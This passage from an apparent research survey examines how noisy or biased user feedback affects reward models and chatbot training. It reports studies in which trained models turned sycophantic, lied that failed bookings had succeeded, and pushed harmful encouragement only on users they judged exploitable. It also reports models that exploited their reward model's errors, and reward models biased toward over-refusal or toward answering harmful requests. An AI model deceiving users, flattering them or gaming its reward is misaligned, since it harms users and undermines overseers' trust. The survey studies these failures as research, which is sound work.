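In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of training with random errors. They predict that accuracy improves if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and collapses if J is negative. When J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly changing the test results, and the direction of learning switched when J was near zero, as predicted.

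But training eventually stops, so slower learning usually means a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones.

Two studies from 2025 had suggested that models could tolerate far more noise. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, a model trained only on supposedly wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers.

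Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute both results. They checked 20 of the "wrong" answers used in *Spurious Rewards*, and 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had missed a right answer written in a different form. They then checked the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a program for comparing mathematical expressions, and GPT-5 as a judge. They removed 16.4% of the examples, which left 12,769 problems, and found no right answers in a final sample of 100.

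After training on this cleaned set of wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on right answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points.

Zhu and Kang also tried five supposedly improved training methods on data in which half of the answers were wrong. One method corrected for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rates. All five still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct answers.

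The correction fails because the wrong answers came from the model itself, so the errors aren't random in the sense its formula requires. If the reference for a question is one of the model's common mistakes, the checker rewards that mistake every time and rejects every correct attempt. J is then negative for that question, even if it is positive on average across the dataset. The developer can't tell from the average error rates which questions are affected.

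Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with human errors. They inspected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The noise correction didn't consistently help here either.

Their evidence against *Spurious Rewards* is strong, since the supposedly wrong training data contained many right answers. They object to *The Climb* because real checking programs don't reverse rewards at random. That is a good reason not to rely on its result in practice, but it doesn't make the result false. Gupta and Joshi reach much the same conclusion. In their survey, random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes steadily reduce accuracy.

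Even when the errors are random, results vary more than J alone would predict. In *The Climb*, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions affected. Another study in the survey found that reversing the rewards for every answer in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, so its training data probably included many of them. A poor reward can look useful if it only prompts a model to use what it has memorised.

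Naturally faulty tests can be less harmful than wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accepted some incorrect programs but still separated good programs from bad ones on average. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training. This is the expected result when J is positive. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a developer could have identified in advance.

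### From mathematical answers to conversation

A wrong reference answer often does less damage than a wrong "good" or "bad" label, because every error in such a label produces a wrong reward. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a mistaken answer seldom matches a mistaken reference, and the checker correctly rejects it. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that used a model's most common answer as the reference. At the start, only 37% of the references were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

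In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that training on such tasks can still help when half the labels are wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find items in screenshots and replaced some of the correct locations with random ones. Accuracy was 82.2% with correct labels, 76.2% with half of them wrong, and 71.0% with all wrong, about the same as the 70.6% before training. The model would rarely have chosen the random location, so most of the wrong labels only made an example useless for training. In the formula's terms, r₁ was high but r₀ was close to zero.

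Xu and colleagues raised accuracy with half the labels wrong to 80.2% by encouraging varied answers early in training and confident ones later. The same method made almost no difference in identifying pet breeds, where accuracy with half the labels wrong was 68.5% without it and 68.4% with it. Neither this method nor the correction that Zhu and Kang tested is reliable enough to adopt for chat data without testing it there first.

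One advantage of conversational data is that a reward model learns from many users' reactions to similar responses, so random errors can partly cancel out. In the mathematical experiments, each question usually had one reference answer, and a wrong one misled the model every time the question came up. But errors cancel only across many similar examples, and unusual requests may appear only once in a log.

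The differences between responses are also smaller in conversation. A mathematical answer is usually right or wrong, while two chatbot responses may both be acceptable. Wu notes that the researchers who created HH-RLHF agreed with their annotators on only about 63% of pairs. If 63% of people prefer one response and 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, only 58% of the labels favour it. A developer would then need several hundred labels on comparable pairs to be reasonably sure which response people prefer.

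Zhu and Kang left open-ended tasks for future work, so the losses of 8 to 10 points they reported shouldn't be taken as predictions for chatbots. The experiments on HH-RLHF are more relevant because they use conversations, but their labels came from paid annotators who compared two responses side by side. In a conversation log, a model has to infer the user's judgement from their next message. It may misread some kinds of message much more often than others, and then r₀ and r₁ would vary with the kind of message.

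## What happens when the errors are systematic?

When labelling errors are random, a better kind of response still gets a higher average mark than a worse one. But if the error rates depend on what a response contains, the worse kind can get the higher average mark, and more data then only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

Consider requests that a chatbot should usually refuse, such as requests for help with a crime. Refusing is good 80% of the time, because a few of the requests are harmless, and answering is good 20% of the time. Users complain about every wrong refusal, but also about 70% of the right ones. When they get an answer, they approve of every good one, but also of half the harmful ones. If a labelling model records these reactions perfectly, the marks look like this:

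| Response | Actually good | Good ones marked bad (r₁) | Bad ones marked good (r₀) | Marked good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80% | 70% | 0% | 24% |
| Answer | 20% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

A reward model trained on these marks would give refusals a score of 0.24 and answers 0.60, although refusing is right four times as often as answering. Within each kind of response, good ones still get good marks more often than bad ones do, since Youden's J is 0.3 for refusals and 0.5 for answers. The ranking is wrong only between refusals and answers, because users hold them to different standards.

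Correcting for the average error rates makes this worse. If the log contains equal numbers of refusals and answers, users reject 56% of all good responses and approve of 40% of all bad ones, so the average J is only 0.04. Using these averages to work back from the marks gives (0.24 − 0.40) / 0.04 = −4 for refusals and (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.04 = 5 for answers, which would mean that −400% of refusals and 500% of answers are good. The developer would notice that these results are impossible, but in a milder case the wrong results could look plausible. Using separate error rates for refusals and answers recovers the true 80% and 20%, but to find those rates, someone has to judge the responses without relying on the users.

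### WildReward

Peng and colleagues ran into this problem with real conversations. They built their reward model, WildReward, from the English and Chinese conversations in WildChat-4.8M. They first removed requests that depended on images, tools or outside documents, as well as very short exchanges and histories of more than 20 turns. They then used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to sort the follow-up turns into the five levels of satisfaction, with neutral as the default.

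To recover praise that users had only implied, the researchers compared each neutral message with any positive message within two turns of it. They converted both to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and relabelled the neutral message as positive if the embeddings' similarity was above 0.6. This increased positive examples by 29%. They then checked complaints about refusals and discarded everything still neutral, which left about 186,000 labelled responses. They inspected 100 of these and found little noise.

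The published figures imply about three negative examples for each positive one, even before the similarity rule was applied. The preliminary sample, drawn from the same filtered data, had 17 negatives per positive. Many of the extra positive labels may come from the fallback in the five-level prompt, which let gpt-oss-120b assess the response directly when the user's message was unclear. The preliminary prompt had no such fallback.

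WildReward learns the four remaining grades through ordinal regression. The loss is the sum of its errors in predicting whether the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, so larger mistakes increase the loss more. For a response graded 4, a confident prediction of 1 is wrong on all three, while a prediction of 3 is wrong only on the last.

The researchers trained versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight reward models from 2024, most of them trained on large sets of preference pairs. The table shows percentage scores for the larger version.

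| Test | WildReward-8B | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward did best on two of the seven tests, and on RewardBench it beat only one of the other models. Its clearest success was on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether length and style mislead a reward model. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about wrong long answers, which teaches the model not to reward length. That is plausible, but gpt-oss-120b's own assessments could also have helped, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

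They also compared training sets of equal size and found that the one with ten times as many users consistently produced a better reward model. More users should dilute the effect of any one person's habits, but they can't remove a bias that most users share, such as disliking refusals.

Finally, they used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During training, Llama wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts from another dataset. WildReward scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO. Llama's average on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM, one of the eight other reward models. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the answers. When the researchers built the pairs in advance from the original model's responses, the average rose only to 58.6.

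None of the six tests measured safety, so they couldn't show whether Llama had become more willing to answer requests it should refuse.

### How 572 labels changed the reward model

To check complaints about refusals, Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b decide whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. If both were true, they counted the complaint as unjustified. This check corrected roughly 572 labels, only 0.3% of the final dataset.

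They then trained the smaller version of WildReward without this check, without the recovered praise, and without either. The table gives each model's accuracy on the normal part of RM-Bench. The "should refuse" cases are sensitive requests where refusing is the better response, and the "should answer" cases are harmless requests where answering is better.

| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
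|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal check | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the recovered praise | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the refusal check, accuracy on requests the model should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, which is worse than guessing. The same number of errors spread at random would have shrunk the differences between responses by less than 1%.

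The errors did so much damage because they all fell on one rare kind of response. In a separate analysis of WildChat, Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of responses were refusals. At 1%, WildReward's dataset would contain about 1,860 refusals, so 572 wrong labels would affect nearly a third of them. Many of the other complaints about refusals were presumably justified, because the chatbot had refused something harmless. Without the check, nearly every refusal in the training data might therefore have had a bad grade, and the simplest rule for a reward model to learn would be that refusing is always bad. A model that followed this rule exactly would score 0% on the "should refuse" cases and 100% on the "should answer" cases, and the actual model scored 28.5% and 97.0%.

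The check also lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the corrected model preferred an unnecessary refusal in 28% of those cases. Averaging the two safety columns hides much of this drop, because the average rises from 62.8% without the check to 81.2% with it. The chat, maths and code results would not have revealed the problem either, since none of them changed by more than one percentage point.

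The size of the effect is uncertain. Removing the recovered praise lowered accuracy on the "should refuse" cases by 22 points, although the refusal check was still in place. Removing both the praise and the check did less harm there than removing the check alone. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the researchers left the 572 responses in the data with their wrong labels or removed them. Still, both versions without the check did far worse at recognising correct refusals than either version with it.

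An ordinary audit would probably miss this problem. If 0.3% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 73% chance of containing no errors, and an auditor would need to check about 970 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Someone who found a single error in 100 labels might reasonably conclude that the data were clean. Collecting the complaints that follow refusals and checking 100 of those would be much more efficient.

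Refusals are easy to collect because they use stock phrases, but other systematic errors may be harder to find. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tested searches for failures that nobody in a conversation mentions, such as a chatbot that stops following a formatting instruction after several turns. A small language model first read 507,729 WildChat conversations and flagged 2.9% for errors. On the benchmark's five search tasks, which also cover tweets and other documents, even advanced search systems missed most of the relevant items, while a stronger language model could usually recognise them when given them. To find errors like these, a developer may have to run a small model over the whole log, because search is unreliable.

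### What users praise

WildReward's safety check applies only to complaints. If a chatbot answers a harmful request and the user is delighted, the answer keeps its good grade. In the example at the start of this section, correcting the complaints about refusals would raise the score for refusals from 0.24 to 0.80, but answers would still score 0.60 when they should score 0.20. Refusals would correctly rank above answers, but the gap would be only a third of its true size.

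Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each of two chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They scored the requests with Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read these requests, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request.

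They also rated the quality of the requests on criteria such as specificity and complexity. In WildChat, requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users appreciated good answers to difficult questions. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, they had the lowest. Many came from people trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safety training, who used praise to encourage it to continue. A developer who combines the two logs would therefore give the same label to praise that can mean quite different things.

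The results don't show how much praise rewards harmful answers. The toxicity differences were small, and the language model that chose the requests leading to praise and complaints had doubtful accuracy in the tests described earlier. But the 572 labels in WildReward suggest that even if only a small share of praise rewards harmful answers, it could matter if it is concentrated in one kind of request.

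Liu and colleagues also found that refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, and concluded that users mostly complain about poor answers. This is consistent with the WildReward result, because unjustified complaints about refusals can be a tiny share of all complaints and still be most of the feedback on refusals that a reward model learns from.

### When a longer conversation is a bad sign

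Behavioural signals can also reward the wrong thing. An early example is *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, which used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta released in 2022. The researchers trained classifiers to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would reply at all or send a long or joyful reply. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible responses for each turn, and a classifier chose the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

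| Desired reaction | Lead over the original chatbot | Controversial responses | Unfriendly responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new response, minus the share in which they preferred the original. Choosing responses that would get any reply made the chatbot more controversial and confrontational without making people like it more. The researchers suggest that provocative messages are good at getting one more reply. Choosing responses that would get long replies produced the largest lead, but also made more of the responses unfriendly.

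The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 200 responses for each signal. If so, chance could explain the rise in unfriendly responses, and the rise in controversial ones is borderline significant. The fall in controversial responses when the chatbot aimed for joy is more convincing, but the responses aimed at joy were slightly more likely to be insincere (22.5%, compared with 20.0% for the original chatbot).

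### Who bothers to react?

Even if every reaction were fair, the log would contain only the reactions that people chose to give. This selection bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a chatbot's code is wrong 20% of the time and its answers about history are wrong 40% of the time. Faulty code usually fails when the user runs it, so users complain about 80% of the bad code. They notice and complain about only 10% of the wrong history answers. Overall, users complain about 16% of the code and 4% of the history answers. A developer who counts silence as approval would conclude that the chatbot is better at history.

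Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a way to correct this for behavioural signals such as copying an answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats each signal as the product of two things:

observed signal = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user liked the response and 0 if not. Action is 1 if the user was in a position to react and 0 otherwise. The user copies the response only if both are 1, which gives four groups:

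| Group | Liked the response | Inclined to act | Copied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A response that nobody copied could belong to any of the last three groups. If p is the estimated chance that the user liked it and t is the estimated chance that the user was inclined to act, then:

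chance that an uncopied response was good = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

For example, two responses might each have a 60% chance of being good. The first is a factual answer of a kind that people usually copy, with a t of 0.9. If nobody copies it, the chance that it was good falls to 13%. The second is part of a casual chat, where t is 0.05. If nobody copies that one, the chance falls only to 59%, because people rarely copy such responses.

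ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate p and another to estimate t. It uses their current estimates to calculate the probability that each uncopied response belongs to each group, then trains both networks on those probabilities and repeats. In this example, the factual answer would count as 13% good and 87% bad.

Wang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias if the group probabilities are right, but that condition is hard to meet. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of response, they might like 60% of those responses and be inclined to act half the time, or like 50% and be inclined to act 60% of the time. The formulas treat p and t in the same way, so records of copying alone can't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as an experiment that changes how easy it is to copy an answer.

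The experiments also used simulated behaviour. Wang and colleagues took three datasets of responses rated by people or models, and set the probability that each response would prompt an action according to its true rating. They used the true ratings only for testing. The table shows how much of the variation in those ratings each method explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
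|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied response as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the older corrections | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Counting silence as disapproval clearly gave the worst results here, and older correction methods already provided most of the improvement. Correcting for silence mattered most when users seldom acted. On UltraFeedback, the gap between ImplicitRM and the simplest method was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users acted and about 0.10 when 90% did. All the methods in the table started from an existing reward model, so they had less to learn about quality than a developer would with only a log.

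ImplicitRM can't correct the praise problem, because it assumes that a user who copies a response has good reason to like it. It would count every copied harmful answer as good. It also isn't designed for verbal feedback, where open complaints provide the definite negative examples that copying data lacks. A developer could extend the idea by estimating how likely users are to complain for each kind of request, but would still need independent judgements of some responses that drew no reaction.

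### Flattery learned from ratings

The best-known case of training on biased approval involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

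The update had added a reward based on users' button ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The users' approval was weak evidence for the model because it had the same bias as a reward based on what users like.

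OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so this case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Meta has described similar problems in more detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and found four biases:

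- Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model preferred long answers to questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learned to reward flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so a model could predict the rating from the activity without judging the response.
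- The models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two could easily affect mined text too. In the conversation about the data file, a careful chatbot might have asked what separated the values. The user would have replied "Semicolons", which contains no praise, and then thanked the chatbot for the code. WildReward's similarity rule could give the question some of the credit for those thanks, but only if "Semicolons" and the message of thanks were close enough in meaning, and they probably aren't.

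Comparing only responses to the same request reduces the harm from the third bias, as it does with random errors. This comparison doesn't help with refusals, because a refusal and an answer are competing responses to the same request.

Meta's developers used these predictions only as extra scores when choosing responses for the model to imitate. They decided against using them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of their experience with the twelfth version. Their reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When real users tried it, a measure of how much they used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has exploited the reward model's mistakes.

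Even a modest bias can grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using rewards learned from annotators' comparisons. In the standard form of this training, the chance of a response depends on how likely it was before training and on its reward:

new chance ∝ old chance × exp(β × reward)

Here β controls how strongly training optimizes for the reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement half a point too high. After training, the model would agree 29% of the time with a β of 1 and 65% of the time with a β of 4, although the error in the reward is the same.

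In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. When a booking failed, the trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user wanted to hear that.

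In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The other 98% gave sensible ratings. The model learned to recognise the gameable users from their background descriptions, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and suitable advice to everyone else. At most 2% of the ratings were wrong, which would be harmless if the errors were random. But the errors came from users the model could identify, so it could learn to exploit those errors without losing approval from anyone else.

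The usual safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful examples worked better, but in the booking task the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than a lie. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

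Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how common the ratings are among real users. Given the 2% result, their frequency matters less than it might seem, because a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn the bad behaviour.

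Sycophancy may not always come from training on approval. Researchers often measure it by how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this measure combines how strongly the objection pushes the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. Training after the initial text-prediction stage mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answers, so a model that gives in more often may have become less sure of them without having learned to please users.

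None of these studies of flattery trained a model on feedback mined from the words of follow-up turns. The effect might be weaker with such feedback, since complaints are far more common in it than praise. But a model can avoid complaints by giving in, as DeepSeek's model often did in response to a scripted "Are you sure?". If the user then drops the subject, a developer who counts silence as approval would reward the model for giving in.

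Written feedback has an advantage over buttons because it often includes a reason. If a user writes that the last step of a calculation is wrong, a developer can check that step before using the complaint for training, whereas a thumbs-down on the same answer gives the developer nothing specific to check.

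## Does training on extracted feedback improve models?

Models usually improve after training on extracted feedback, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the users. The training examples also contain well-written answers, often from a stronger model, and a reward model may have removed the worst of them. To isolate the users' contribution, researchers need to train a second model in the same way without the feedback. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) also note in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* that other models wrote the responses in public logs, so gains from feedback are hard to separate from distillation, in which a model improves by imitating another model's answers.

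### Training on praise

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 8,448 responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M that users had apparently praised. The trained and original versions of each model then wrote the last reply in conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection written by human contributors. GPT-4 preferred the trained version's reply in 65% of cases for Pythia-1.4B, 74% for Pythia-2.8B and 78% for Mistral-7B. A human annotator compared 100 pairs for each model without knowing which reply was which, and preferred the trained version's in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of cases, respectively.

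The starting models had been trained to predict text but not to answer questions, so training on almost any collection of chats might have improved them. To test this, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on an equally large random sample of LMSYS responses. They also trained the model that had learned from praised responses further with KTO, using both praised responses and responses that users had called wrong. The table shows how often GPT-4 and two reward models preferred each version to the original Mistral-7B.

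| Training data | GPT-4 | FsfairX | Eurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random responses | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| Praised responses | 78% | 72% | 70% |
| Praised responses, then KTO with complaints | 79% | 75% | 74% |

Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on praise. According to GPT-4, choosing praised responses added three percentage points and using the complaints added one more. All three judges ranked the versions in the same order, which is some reassurance, but the researchers tested significance only for the wins over the untrained model. A three-point gap would exceed the usual margin of error only with about 1,500 comparisons per version, assuming the comparisons were independent. The KTO version also had more training than the others, and no control trained for as long without the complaints.

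The three-point difference could understate the value of praise. If only half of the extracted praise was genuine, as with the team's two-category prompt, about half of the "praised" responses were little different from a random sample. But the difference could also overstate the value of praise, because LMSYS includes both weak and strong models, and users presumably praise the stronger ones more often. A comparison with a random sample containing the same mix of models would have shown whether praise did more than select responses from stronger models.

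### Using what the user said

Liu and colleagues tested whether a complaint's content is more useful than knowing only that the feedback was negative. They collected requests from WildChat and LMSYS that had led to complaints, and had GPT-4o-mini write new responses. It either answered each request from scratch or revised the original response using the user's complaint. As a further control, it answered randomly chosen requests from scratch.

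The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, which was already a chatbot, on 20,000 responses of each kind. They also trained both models with KTO, using the original responses and the polarity of users' reactions. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 of the longer and more complex tasks in WildBench. These are the results for training data from WildChat:

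| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original responses, KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

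KTO improved Mistral, which had not been trained to chat, but slightly lowered Vicuna's WildBench score. With LMSYS data, that score fell further, to 21.3, and Vicuna's MT-Bench score didn't change. These results are a good reason not to judge feedback by whether it improves a model never trained to chat.

Imitating GPT-4o-mini helped much more. It made little difference whether the requests had led to complaints. On WildBench, answers to random requests gave the best result for both models and both logs. On MT-Bench, choosing requests that had led to complaints helped Vicuna and hurt Mistral. (The paper's text counts an improvement in three of the four cases, but its table has only two.)

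Compared with answering the same requests from scratch, using the complaint's content raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases, by up to 0.55 points. But it lowered the WildBench score in all four, by 4 to 20 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on past failures may help with easy tasks but not hard ones, or a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow WildBench requests less closely, because they are already clear and detailed. The second explanation fits the data-file example, where a model could learn from the correction to favour semicolons in general. Such guesses could harm responses to fully specified requests while doing no harm on short, vague questions.

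The experiment also has a flaw that could explain part of the drop. The prompt included the original response when GPT-4o-mini used the complaint, but not when it answered from scratch. The original response often came from a weaker model, and GPT-4o-mini may have kept some of that response's structure or mistakes. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the complaint from the effect of starting from a poor draft.

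A separate test on LMSYS fits this explanation. When a reward model was given only the original request, it preferred the revised response to the one written from scratch in 19% of cases. When it was also given the user's complaint, it did so in 48% of cases. That is still no advantage for the revised response, even though GPT-4o-mini wrote it to address that complaint.

### Building pairs from complaints

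Shi and colleagues reported more encouraging results with a similar method a year earlier. They used GPT-4o to find complaints in WildChat, and it agreed moderately with human annotators on dissatisfaction (kappa = 0.50). For each complaint, GPT-4o summarised what the user seemed to want, such as short and direct answers. The conversation up to the disappointing response became the prompt, and that response became the rejected one in a preference pair. GPT-4o then wrote the preferred response, with instructions that included the summary and a reminder that the response should be safe. This produced 20,281 pairs.

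In a second version, the model being trained wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without it. The researchers kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o judged that the response written with the summary suited the user better. Improvement is easier to attribute to the feedback in this version, because there is no stronger model's writing to copy. GPT-4o still had a large influence, since it wrote the summaries and chose the pairs.

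For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with no user reactions. GPT-4o decided which response was better. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 questions, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback, own responses | Complaints, own responses | UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's responses | Complaints, GPT-4o's responses |
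|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 28.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 38.3% | 42.6% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

UltraFeedback alone accounts for most of the improvement in most rows. Shi and colleagues' dataset beat UltraFeedback in 19 of the 24 comparisons they report across models, versions and scores, though they describe it as consistently better. The largest lead was on Arena-Hard, where Qwen 2 trained on its own responses scored 36.1% with complaints and 29.2% with UltraFeedback.

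The two datasets also contain different requests. Prompts averaged 929 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the complaint data and 159 in UltraFeedback, because the complaint data includes earlier parts of real conversations. Training on such conversations could help even if the model ignored the complaints. The comparison lacks a control with new answers to the same WildChat prompts, written without the summaries. Liu and colleagues' experiment included such a control, which beat the complaint-guided answers on WildBench.

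Shi and colleagues also tested the models on requests from users whose conversations they had not used for training. Llama 3 trained on complaints beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. The win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge had a checklist of the user's preferences, but such checklists favour models trained on the same kind of summary.

### Rewriting responses with follow-ups

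Jin and colleagues included the control that Shi and colleagues lacked. They kept WildChat users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with ones generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When a user's next message refined the request or commented on the answer, Llama rewrote its response accordingly. They then used DPO to train Llama to prefer the rewrite to its original response. They also gave Llama a "persona", a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from their other conversations.

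This design prevents Llama from simply imitating ChatGPT, but the users were reacting to ChatGPT's answers, so their complaints may not apply to Llama's. For example, if a user complained that ChatGPT had lost the column names, Llama's replacement answer might already include them.

In the control, Llama wrote a new response without seeing its first attempt or the follow-up. OpenAI's o3 then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations the researchers had set aside. The table also shows scores on general benchmarks, which don't involve particular users.

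| Training method | Win rate against ChatGPT on WildChat | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New responses from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by follow-ups | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Generic rewards | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Persona-based rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Training on rewrites guided by follow-ups raised the win rate on WildChat by 19.5 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for training on new responses written from scratch. The 5.7-point difference is a reasonable estimate of what the follow-ups added, although the from-scratch control has the same flaw as the one Liu and colleagues used. On the general benchmarks, the follow-ups added about one point or less.

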